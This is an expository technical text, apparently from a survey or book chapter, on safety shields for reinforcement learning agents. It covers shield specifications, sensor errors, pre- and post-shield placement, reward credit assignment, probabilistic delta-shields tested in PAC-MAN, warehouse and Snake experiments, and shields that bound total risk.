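Even with a perfect model, a shield enforces only its specification. The tank's specification does not cover water temperature, so the shield would let an agent make the tank lukewarm by adding cold water. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built for Seaquest covers only oxygen and surfacing, so it does not protect the submarine from being hit.

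The formula may also differ from what the designer meant. Suppose the designer wants the valve to stay open for three seconds after opening and writes G(open → (X open ∧ XX open)). Once the valve opens, this formula forces it to stay open forever, because the rule applies again at every step when it is open. The designer would notice the mistake, since the game would have no winning strategy. A rule that is too weak is harder to spot. If the original rule lacked the term XXX open, the valve would have to stay open for only two seconds. The program would still compute a shield, with an opening limit of 95 litres, and the valve would wear out faster.

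People are not good at catching such errors by reading. *STL* (2023) concludes from tests with human participants that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods are overconfident about this. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of people who verify software, one participant points out that even after a successful proof "you have to know that your specification is good". Another finds specifications harder to understand than the code. Participants check specifications by manual review, against existing documentation or with concrete test cases.

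### Labels that sensors get wrong

The correctness theorem also assumes accurate labels. Suppose the tank's gauge always reads 2 litres low. At a true level of 95 litres it shows 93, and the shield allows the agent to open the valve. The gauge may then show 95, 97 and 99 while the true level reaches 101. The displayed levels satisfy the specification and are consistent with the abstraction, so the alarm described above would not go off. Only a second sensor or an inspection would reveal the fault. If the designer knows that the gauge can be off by up to 2 litres, the model can include this error, and the shield would then forbid opening the valve at any reading above 91.

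Neural networks that read camera images rarely have such a firm error limit. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) studied an airplane that has to follow the center line of a taxiway, using a small simulated robot in place of the plane. A network classifies each image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, replaces that single answer with a set that contains the true combination with a chosen probability. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe for every combination in the set.

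This generally made failures less likely than a shield that used only the network's single answer. But with larger sets, often no action was safe for every member, and the plane got stuck. At 95% coverage, the plane still completed its run more often than with the single-answer shield, but at higher coverage it completed its run less often. The coverage guarantee also requires calibration images that resemble those the shielded plane will encounter. The researchers used images from random placements on the taxiway, and left a proof of safety for the whole system to future work.

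In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) built shields that use both the history of readings and measured error rates. In their taxiing model, a plane that always knew its true state could avoid failure with certainty by following the underlying shield. Their most cautious new shield allows an action only if it is safe with probability at least 0.9, given the readings so far. With realistic misreadings, 25.5% of 200 simulated runs using this shield failed within 20 steps, and another 21.5% got stuck. The proven lower bound on the probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

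## Grid worlds, a car and Seaquest: placing the shield before or after the learner

Solving the safety game determines which actions are safe in each state. The designer can then place the shield before the agent's choice, to limit the options, or after it, to correct the choice. Alshiekh and colleagues described both placements and tested shields on four kinds of simulated task. Both placements are equally safe, because both keep the game inside the same winning region, but they differ in what the learner must be able to do and what it learns from.

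### The two loops

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, adds a step at the start of the usual learning loop:

1. The shield reads the label of the current state and gives the agent a list of safe actions.
2. The agent picks one of them.
3. The environment carries out the action, moves to a new state and returns a reward.
4. The agent updates its policy, and the shield updates its own state.

A post-posed shield, or post-shield, steps in later:

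1. The agent picks any action.
2. The shield passes the action on if it is safe and otherwise substitutes a safe one.
3. The environment carries out the action it receives, moves to a new state and returns a reward.
4. The agent receives the reward along with the name of the executed action, and updates its policy.

If the water tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, the pre-shield's list contains only "closed". If the agent chooses "open", the post-shield changes it to "closed".

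### What each placement demands of the learner

A preemptive shield needs a learner that chooses only from the list of actions it is given. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls such a learner "pre-shield-ready" and defines it as a function that takes the history, the current observation and a set of actions, and returns a probability distribution over that set.

In practice, the list is usually an action mask, which marks each action as allowed or forbidden. As Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it, masking turns a policy π into

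π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b | s),

where φ(s, a) is 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot would move north with probability 0.5, east with 0.3, and south and west with 0.1 each. If there is a wall to the north, the mask changes the other three probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. East remains three times as likely as south or west.

Learners that estimate the value of actions must also apply the mask when they update their estimates. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the return from each action, and it updates each estimate using the best action in the next state. Krasowski and colleagues point out that with masking, this action should be chosen only from the safe ones. Otherwise the estimate could include a return that the agent can never collect.

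A post-posed shield has no such requirements. The learner only has to cope with the environment sometimes carrying out a different action from the one the learner picked.

The designer has to choose the replacement action. Alshiekh and colleagues use an arbitrary but fixed safe action. Pranger and Könighofer's software library lets the user choose a default such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest estimated value. Krasowski and colleagues also describe drawing a safe action at random.

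This choice changes how often the agent tries each action. If the shield replaces "north" with a random safe move, the robot in the example goes east with probability 0.47 and south or west with probability 0.27 each. If the shield always substitutes "west", the robot goes west with probability 0.6, although its own policy picks west with probability only 0.1. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a post-posed shield may lower performance by forcing actions that are safe but far from optimal.

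The placements also differ in how much computation they need when the shield has to check actions at run time. A mask has to check every action, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of actions. A post-shield needs only one check and one action already known to be safe as a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues note that a post-shield may be the only feasible option in complex tasks with little time per step.

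Könighofer and colleagues base their 2025 advice mainly on the available software. Deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly, both have versions that accept masks, so a pre-shield is simple to add. Without such a version, a pre-shield can be difficult to integrate, whereas a post-shield only has to overwrite the unsafe action. In their lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan also describe post-shields as easier to combine with some deep learning algorithms.

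### Which action gets the reward

Suppose again that the tank holds 95 litres, the agent picks "open" and a post-posed shield keeps the valve closed. The environment returns a reward, but for an action that the agent did not pick. In Q-learning, the agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a little toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

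which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The designer must decide which estimate to move.

| Rule | Estimate for "open" (proposed) | Estimate for "closed" (executed) |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the proposal | moves toward a punishment | moves according to the reward |
| Share the reward | moves according to the reward | moves according to the reward |
| Update the executed action only | stays the same | moves according to the reward |

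Alshiekh and colleagues propose the first two rules. With punishment, the agent learns that opening the valve at 95 litres is bad without ever doing it. But the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, for example if the agent never proposed "open" at 96 litres during training, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The shield also has to stay on if the two actions share the reward. The value estimates for "open" and "closed" then approach each other, so the agent does not learn to prefer "closed", and a policy that picks "open" at 95 litres can be optimal. This is harmless while the shield changes "open" to "closed", but without the shield the same policy could overflow the tank.

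Könighofer and colleagues recommend the third rule, which ties the reward to the action that the shield chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly advises that the critic, the part of a learner that estimates returns, should learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. Under the third rule, the agent learns nothing about the action it proposed. If all estimates start at 0 and every safe action uses energy, which counts as a negative reward, "open" will keep looking better than "closed". The agent will go on proposing "open", so it still needs the shield under this rule too.

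Punishing an unsafe action can also make a neural network less likely to choose it in states where it is safe. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, study agents that train without a mask in games where many actions are useless or dangerous most of the time. In their example, an agent has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" is invalid everywhere in the corridor, so each training step there makes it less likely. The network uses much the same features for the corridor and the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent reaches it.

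They prove that under certain conditions, after T training steps, the probability of choosing the action at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the total suppression over those steps. Masking prevents this because a masked action has probability zero in the corridor and contributes nothing to the update. They count unsafe actions as invalid, so an agent punished by a post-posed shield could run into the same problem.

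A preemptive shield avoids the question of which action to credit, since the agent always carries out the action it picked, but it is no easier to remove. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that a policy trained with masks fails without them because the network never had to learn when an action is valid. They trained a network to predict the masks as well, and it scored 43.2 with its own predictions and 43.9 with the true masks. Predicted masks would not be enough for a shield, since they come with no guarantee.

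### Ranked proposals

A post-posed shield may replace an action with one the agent considers poor. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking (a¹, …, aᵏ) of its preferred actions. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and picks a different safe action only if none of the ranked ones is safe.

Suppose a robot in a corner with walls to the north and east ranks its actions north, east, west. The shield rejects the first two and moves the robot west. After this single step, the agent can update its estimate for west from the reward and its estimates for north and east by either of the first two rules in the table. If all k ranked actions are unsafe, the agent can make k + 1 updates, because it can also update the action the shield chooses instead.

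If the agent ranks every action, a post-posed shield always executes the highest-ranked safe action. An agent that always takes its top choice would pick the same action from a pre-shield's list. Q-learning makes this easy because its estimates already rank the actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q-learning this way and chooses the best action that its shield allows.

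### The first experiments

In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues presented the first evidence of how shields affect a reinforcement learning agent in practice. Their experiments used small tasks, and most of the models were exact or close to it.

In two of the experiments, a robot moved north, south, east or west through a grid world and had to visit colored regions in a fixed order. It received a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a safety rule. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for each pair of state and action, and sometimes made random moves to explore.

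The smaller grid had 9 × 9 cells, with walls and four bombs. The robot was not allowed to hit a wall or to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The second rule depends on the recent past, much like the valve rule, and one can write it in LTL as

G ¬(bomb ∧ X bomb ∧ XX bomb).

The larger grid had 15 × 9 cells and an opponent that circled the center. The robot had to avoid the walls and the opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger one. Both shields used a precise model of the grid.

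Only the unshielded agents ever had negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. On the 9 × 9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also trained an agent with large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield. It did not reach the maximum reward and learned no faster than an ordinary unshielded agent. A shielded agent that ranked three actions and was punished for the rejected ones did reach the maximum.

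On the 15 × 9 grid, the shield's setup mattered more. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the optimal path. Agents that proposed a single action or received punishments settled on a worse one. Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain why punishment led to a worse path here but not on the smaller grid.

In the third experiment, a car had to drive clockwise around a block in a 480 × 480 pixel area without hitting a wall. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The agent was a deep Q-network with three hidden layers. Its inputs were the car's two coordinates and the sine and cosine of its heading, and its outputs were eight possible headings.

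The shield needed far less information, only which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. By a rough calculation, this can be enough because a car driving straight at a wall needs 90 / 7.5 = 12 steps for a quarter turn and comes less than 25 pixels closer during the turn. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a preemptive and a post-posed shield, each in 2 seconds. Without a shield, the agent improved over time but still crashed at the end of the simulation. The shielded agent, which received no punishment for corrected actions, learned faster and never crashed.

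Seaquest, the Atari submarine game, was the only task the researchers had not designed themselves. The agent, again a deep Q-network, saw only the screen images. The shield required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface while it had enough oxygen but no rescued divers on board. With the shield, the agent never broke either rule and scored about the same as without it.

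The shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the game simulator, so it did not have to interpret the images. The experiment therefore avoids the perception errors that a shield on a real submarine would face.

The last experiment returned to the water tank. Alshiekh and colleagues made the heater's energy consumption depend on the water level, with several local minima where an agent could get stuck. They trained agents with Q-learning and with SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. All the agents found an optimal policy, but those with a post-posed shield found it much sooner.

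Across the four tasks, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. Alshiekh and colleagues do not state how many training runs each result is based on, so it is hard to tell how much of the shielded agents' faster learning was due to chance. The section on the delivery drone covers later evidence on learning speed and the argument that shielded learners still converge.

### Later evidence on credit

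Krasowski and colleagues compared the rules for assigning credit more systematically. Besides the rules that update the executed action, they tested updating only the proposed action, with or without a penalty. Their two tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They trained agents with five learning algorithms and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

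On the quadrotor, when the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, agents earned the highest reward and needed the fewest interventions if they updated only the proposed action and subtracted a penalty from its reward. These agents also outperformed the average unshielded agent. Updating the executed action, either alone or together with a penalty for the proposed one, lowered performance.

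This result conflicts with the advice to tie the reward to the shield's action, but the conflict depends partly on the algorithm. The drop was especially clear with PPO, an on-policy method, which assumes that its training data come from its current policy. The shield violates this assumption when it substitutes an action. For example, the robot goes west six times in ten when its policy would do so once in ten. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn from actions chosen by another policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and updating only the executed action if the method is off-policy.

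The 15 × 9 grid shows that penalties are not a safe default for every task, and Krasowski and colleagues expect some environments to require careful tuning. With PPO and a small set of discrete actions, a mask can avoid the problem. Masks are harder to use when actions are continuous, such as the thrust of a rotor. For this case, Krasowski and colleagues propose stretching or shrinking the agent's whole range of actions to fit the safe range, which requires both ranges to be boxes with the same center. This method performed well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor, where replacing unsafe actions worked better on average.

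## PAC-MAN and a warehouse: blocking actions by their probability of harm

The shields described so far block every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. This works for the water tank because some valve setting is always safe. It works less well in the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player steers PAC-MAN through a maze to collect dots while ghosts chase him. If the ghosts sometimes turn at random, a safety game must allow for the possibility that at every junction they might all turn the worst possible way and close off every exit. There are few positions, if any, from which PAC-MAN can escape such ghosts forever, and in every other position the shield has no safe action to allow.

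Rare faults cause the same problem. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors and actuators, which seldom fail but sometimes do so catastrophically. A model that omits these faults is too optimistic, and one that assumes they always happen is too pessimistic to be useful. If a drone's motor failed once in a million flights and the drone crashed without it, an absolute shield would never let the drone take off.

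In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) proposed a δ-shield, which blocks an action if its probability of harm is much higher than that of the safest action available in the same state. To build one for PAC-MAN, a designer needs a list of the ghosts' possible moves and the probability of each.

### A model of the ghosts

Jansen and colleagues get these probabilities by watching each ghost in small mazes and counting its moves. They assume that a ghost responds to PAC-MAN's rough position, such as "near and to the north", and not to the exact cell. They therefore divide the maze into zones relative to the ghost. If h(e, c) is the number of times a ghost at some junction took corridor e while PAC-MAN was in zone c, the estimated probability of that move is

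h(e, c) / Σ h(e′, c),

where the sum runs over all corridors that leave the junction. Suppose a ghost reached a junction 100 times with PAC-MAN near and to the north, and went north 70 times, east 20 times and west 10 times. The model gives these moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Such estimates contain sampling error, which the section on shields learned from data deals with. Because the zones are relative to the ghost, the same model also works in larger mazes.

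The ghost models and the maze together form what Jansen and colleagues call the safety-relevant MDP. Its states record where PAC-MAN and the ghosts are and whose turn it is. PAC-MAN's moves are the actions, and the ghosts move randomly, according to the estimated probabilities.

The model leaves out the dots, which affect the score but not whether a ghost catches PAC-MAN. Each dot is either present or gone, so including it would double the number of states. For the classic maze, the safety-relevant MDP has roughly 10¹² states, while the full one has 10⁵⁰. The learner still plays the full game, with dots and rewards.

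### The risk of an action

The next step is to calculate the probability that a ghost catches PAC-MAN within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from state s within h steps that any policy can achieve. Then

x(s, h) = 1 if s is bad,

x(s, 0) = 0 if s is not bad, and otherwise

x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ and the sum runs over all next states s′. The risk of a particular action a is the same sum without the minimum. It is the probability of harm if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.

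A program starts with h = 0 and works up to the full horizon. Könighofer and colleagues note that this takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The general technique is called probabilistic model checking, and Jansen and colleagues used an existing program, Storm, to do it.

The δ-shield allows action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk(safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. For δ = 0.5, this allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one.

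Suppose PAC-MAN is at a junction with three exits and the horizon is two moves. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Move | Probability of capture on this move | Lowest risk on the next move | Risk over both moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Right | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118 |
| Up | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

After moving right, PAC-MAN could continue with a risk of 0.1 or turn back with a risk of 0.25, and the recursion uses the smaller risk. Although right is the safest single move, left is safest over two moves. With δ = 1, the shield allows only left. With δ = 0.4, the limit is 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, so the shield also allows right. With δ = 0.25, the limit is 0.2, and the shield allows all three moves. With δ = 0, it blocks nothing.

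The safest action always passes the test, so the agent always has at least one option. Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield therefore doesn't change the lowest achievable risk in any state. This lets them compute the shield for one state without knowing what it does in the others.

Because the test is relative, it can be strict in one state and lenient in another. If moving left had no risk, the limit would be zero for every positive δ. The shield would then block any other move with a positive risk, even one in a million, and would be as strict as an absolute shield over the same horizon. But if the safest move had a risk of 0.4, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow a move with a risk of 0.8.

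Jansen and colleagues chose a relative test because in some states every action is dangerous. A fixed limit λ, which allows an action only if its risk is at most λ, could leave the agent with no action in such a state. Heck and colleagues also experimented with an additive δ-shield, which uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. An additive test can allow an action with a tiny risk even when a completely safe action exists.

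The shield stores the risks in a table, so δ can change during a game without any new computation. When the agent stops making progress, for example because the shield keeps it away from the last dots, Jansen and colleagues lower δ a little to allow more actions, then restore it once the agent makes progress again.

### Making the computation feasible

Even 10¹² states are too many to analyze at once. Jansen and colleagues reduce the work in several ways, and some of these make the calculated risks less accurate.

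The horizon is limited to 10 steps because, over an unlimited horizon, the probability that a ghost eventually catches PAC-MAN is often 1 whatever PAC-MAN does. All actions would then be equally risky, so a δ-shield would block none of them, while a shield with a fixed limit below 1 would block them all. Errors in the learned ghost model also accumulate over longer horizons. The drawback is that the shield doesn't account for traps that take more than 10 steps to close, so it may let PAC-MAN enter a long dead end that no ghost can reach within 10 steps.

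A short horizon also makes it possible to compute the shield piece by piece. For each position where PAC-MAN has to decide, the model checker needs only the states that the game can reach within 10 steps, and it can ignore ghosts that are too far away to matter. This replaces one huge model with many models of roughly a million states each, which several processors can work on in parallel.

Finally, they calculate the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the results. For two ghosts with risks p₁ and p₂, the combined risk is

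p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂,

so risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.28. This formula requires the two captures to be independent events, and Jansen and colleagues state that they are. For a fixed route this is reasonable, because each ghost in the model responds to PAC-MAN and not to the other ghosts. But the risks in the formula are minimums, and the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

The method can badly underestimate the danger of being surrounded. Suppose PAC-MAN is in the middle of a corridor without side exits, and a ghost approaches from each end, five cells away. PAC-MAN could escape either ghost alone by leaving at the other end, so each separate calculation gives a risk of zero. The combined risk is then also zero, although one of the ghosts is certain to catch PAC-MAN.

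### Results in the maze and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on four mazes. The agent gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. It used a simple form of Q-learning with three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. The table gives averages over the 300 training games.

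| Maze | Ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Seconds to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 | 584 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 | 1,072 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 | 3,681 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 | 19,941 |

With one ghost, the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. But a game ends only when PAC-MAN clears the maze or a ghost catches it, so the ghost still caught the shielded agent in about one game in six.

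With four ghosts, the agent never won, with or without the shield, but the shield raised its score from −129 to 340. To score 340 in a lost game, the agent must eat at least 84 dots, while −129 requires only 37, so the shielded agent survived much longer. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a 10-step horizon is too short to keep the ghosts from encircling PAC-MAN. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may also have contributed to the losses, since this method goes wrong when ghosts encircle PAC-MAN.

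The shielded agent also had more information than the unshielded one. Its own features covered only its immediate surroundings, but the shield used a model of the ghosts to estimate risk 10 steps ahead. Much of the higher win rate probably comes from this planning rather than from faster learning. Comparing the shielded agent with an unshielded one that could use the same risk estimates would help separate the two effects.

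The second task was set in a simulated warehouse, where a forklift collects packages from shelves and delivers them to the exit. Other forklifts do the same, and some corridors are too narrow for two of them to pass. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) varied how many crossings the shield covered, starting with those closest to the exit, where traffic is heaviest.

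Without a shield, the forklift delivered all its packages in 16% of runs. Shielding two crossings raised the success rate to 31%, four to 59% and eight to 71%. The average score rose from −186 to 420. Shielding more crossings had very little further effect, so a designer who knows where accidents tend to happen can save computation by leaving most of the map unshielded.

### Computing the shield while the agent moves

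The shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours to compute on a single processor core. Most of that work went into situations the agent might never encounter, and a new maze would require a new computation. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) instead computes the shield during operation. This method uses the fact that many agents don't have to decide at every step. For example, a robot in a corridor has no choice to make until it reaches the next crossing.

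As soon as the robot enters the corridor, the program starts to work on the next decision:

1. It lists the places where the other agents could be when the robot arrives, with their probabilities.
2. From each of these situations, it builds a small MDP that covers the next h steps.
3. It calculates the lowest achievable risk for every corridor the robot could take next.
4. When the robot reaches the crossing, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky.

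These risks are averages over the possible positions of the other agents. Suppose a corridor is deadly if an opponent turns left and harmless if the opponent turns right, and both turns are equally likely. The corridor's risk is then 0.5. If the opponent turns before the robot arrives, the program can update the risk to 1 or 0, provided there is enough time.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own color before the opponent does. A snake loses if it runs into its opponent or itself, and the shield has to prevent these collisions.

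For each horizon from 10 to 29 steps, 200 shield computations were timed. Up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds. The number of possible positions also grows exponentially with a snake's length, but longer snakes made little difference to the time because it depends on how much can happen in the near future rather than on the size of the whole game.

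With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded agent never lost a game to a collision during training. Afterwards it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still active, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) added experiments with deep Q-learning and a fixed limit λ on the risk. If no action stayed within the limit, the shield allowed only the safest one. During training, a limit of 0.01 led to slightly lower rewards than a limit of 0.5. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to eat its own.

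In another of these experiments, the rewards encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which is a risky way to win. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield at λ = 0.01 and 1,000 without one. With the shield, the agents won between 906 and 925 games and never lost through a collision, whether or not they had trained with a shield. Without it, the agent trained unshielded won 870 games, while those trained with shields won 698 to 776.

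Online shielding has no guaranteed limit on computation time, so the agent may reach a crossing before the shield has computed the risks. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where waiting is acceptable. It is unlikely to work for an agent that must decide at every step, because there would be almost no time between decisions and the small MDPs would become very large. They also advise using a horizon longer than the distance between neighboring decision points. Otherwise the agent could enter a corridor and find every exit dangerous.

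### Small risks that add up

The program computes the risks, whether in advance or during the game, on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action. But the agent doesn't have to, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this in their 2025 article with an agent that takes four steps. At each step it can choose action A, which is completely safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification allows at most a 0.1 probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps, so the agent may take B only once.

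Now suppose a shield allows any action whose risk is at most 0.1. At the first step, B has a risk of exactly 0.1, because the agent could choose A from then on. The shield allows it. If nothing bad happens, the calculation at the second step is the same, and B passes again. An agent that takes B every time reaches a bad state with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

more than three times the limit, although each choice passed the test.

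The shield could remember that the agent has already taken B and block it from then on. Könighofer and colleagues decided against this because such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of past risks even when those risks caused no harm. The shield could also forbid B altogether. That works here, but in other models it would leave the agent with no action, even though safe policies exist.

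A δ-shield would block B in this example, since A has no risk, but it fails when some risk is unavoidable. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the last of three steps leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose to take an additional risk of 0.1. If it does so and then acts safely, its total risk from that step on is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, compared with 0.1 for the safest action. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows this both times, because 0.19 is less than twice 0.1. An agent that takes both risks ends up in a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which would exceed a risk bound of 0.2 for the whole run.

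Changing δ does not solve this in general. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every risk bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield lets the agent make a series of choices that no policy within the bound would make. The shield can also be too strict. If the bound is 0.1 and the only dangerous action in the model has a risk of 0.01, no policy can exceed the bound, but the δ-shield still blocks that action when a completely safe one is available.

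The gap between local and total risk grows with the length of a run, because the horizon moves forward with the agent and each test leaves out the risks already taken. An agent that takes a risk of 0.01 a hundred times comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Some newer shields bound the total risk (see the next section). *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with one such shield on a version of PAC-MAN with about 100,000 states and a bound of 0.01.

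## A five-state decision problem: keeping total risk below a bound

Ideally, a shield that bounds the total risk of a run would make every policy safe and be maximally permissive, like the water tank's shield. Heck and colleagues used a five-state counterexample to prove that no shield can have both properties in general when the specification tolerates some risk.

### Why no shield can do both

Each run starts in state s₀, where the agent's only action leads to s₁ or s₂, each with probability 1/2. In either state, the agent can take a safe action, which ends the run in a harmless state, or a fatal action, which always leads to the bad state. The risk bound ν for the whole run is 0.5.

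| Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Total risk | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| fatal | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

The agent may also choose at random. If it takes the fatal action with probability a in s₁ and b in s₂, its total risk is (a + b)/2, so the policy is safe exactly when a + b ≤ 1.

Suppose some shield had both properties, and consider a reckless agent that would take the fatal action in either state. When a run reaches s₁, the agent proposes the fatal action. The shield's only inputs are the history of the run and this proposal, and both would be the same if the agent planned to take the safe action in s₂. That policy is safe, so the shield has to let the fatal action through. By the same argument, it has to do so in s₂. The reckless agent then always ends up in the bad state, which contradicts the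 assumption that the shield makes every policy safe.

The bound applies to all branches of a run together, but the shield observes only one of them. The correct decision in s₁ depends on what the agent would have done in s₂. A longer memory would not help, because the shield already has the complete history and this information is not in it.

If the bound is 0, the shield can check each branch separately, because a fatal action in any state that the run can reach breaks the bound by itself. Heck and colleagues extend the counterexample to every bound strictly between 0 and 1. If the bound is 0.2, for instance, the first step could lead to s₁ and s₂ with probability 0.2 each and otherwise end the run safely. The total risk is then 0.2(a + b), so the agent is again safe exactly when a + b ≤ 1.

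### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since a shield cannot have both properties, Heck and colleagues define a weaker version of each.

| Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong safety | The total risk of the shielded agent stays within the bound, whatever policy the agent follows. |
| Strong permissiveness | The shield never changes a choice of a safe policy. |
| Weak safety | At every point of a run, some safe policy would have made all the choices carried out so far. |
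| Weak permissiveness | The shield changes a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made all the agent's choices so far, including this one. |

Weak safety assumes the agent is safe until its behavior shows otherwise. In the five-state problem, it permits the reckless agent's actions, because a safe policy could have taken the same actions on each branch. Weak permissiveness allows a shield to assume the agent is unsafe until it has shown that it is safe. Such a shield may block the fatal action in both states, but it may not interfere with the safe action, because an agent that takes the safe action in s₁ has a total risk of at most 0.5, whatever it would do in s₂.

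Two simple shields each combine one strong guarantee with one weak one. Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from s that any policy can achieve, and V_max(s) the highest. Q_min(s, d) and Q_max(s, d) are the corresponding probabilities if the agent first makes the choice d, which may be random. For a run through the states s₀, …, s_t, with the choices d₁, …, d_t so far and a new proposal d_{t+1}, Heck and colleagues define

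incurred risk = Σ Pr(k) · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) − V_min(sₖ)),

incurred safety = Σ Pr(k) · (V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ₊₁)),

where the sums run from k = 0 to t and Pr(k) is the probability, given the agent's choices, that a run begins with the same k steps. The incurred risk measures how much more dangerous the choices were than the safest possible ones. The incurred safety measures how much less dangerous they were than the worst possible ones.

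The optimistic shield allows a proposal if the incurred risk is at most ν − V_min(s₀). This amounts to assuming that the agent would act as safely as possible on every branch the run did not take. The pessimistic shield allows a proposal if the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − ν, which amounts to assuming that the agent would act as dangerously as possible on those branches. If a proposal fails a shield's test, that shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

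Heck and colleagues calculate both quantities for their three-step example from the previous section, in which the last step has an unavoidable risk of 0.1 and the agent can take an extra risk of 0.1 at each of the first two. V_min is 0.1 in all three states, V_max is 0.271, 0.19 and 0.1, and the bound is 0.2. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the first step to decide whether to take the extra risk. The incurred risk is

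0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045.

The limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss. The incurred safety is

0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.0405.

This is less than the required 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so the pessimistic shield blocks it.

An agent that tosses a coin at both steps has a total risk of about 0.188, so it is safe, and the pessimistic shield interferes with it needlessly. The shield does so because it must also guard against an agent that tosses a coin at the first step and then takes the second risk for certain, which would bring the total to 0.2305.

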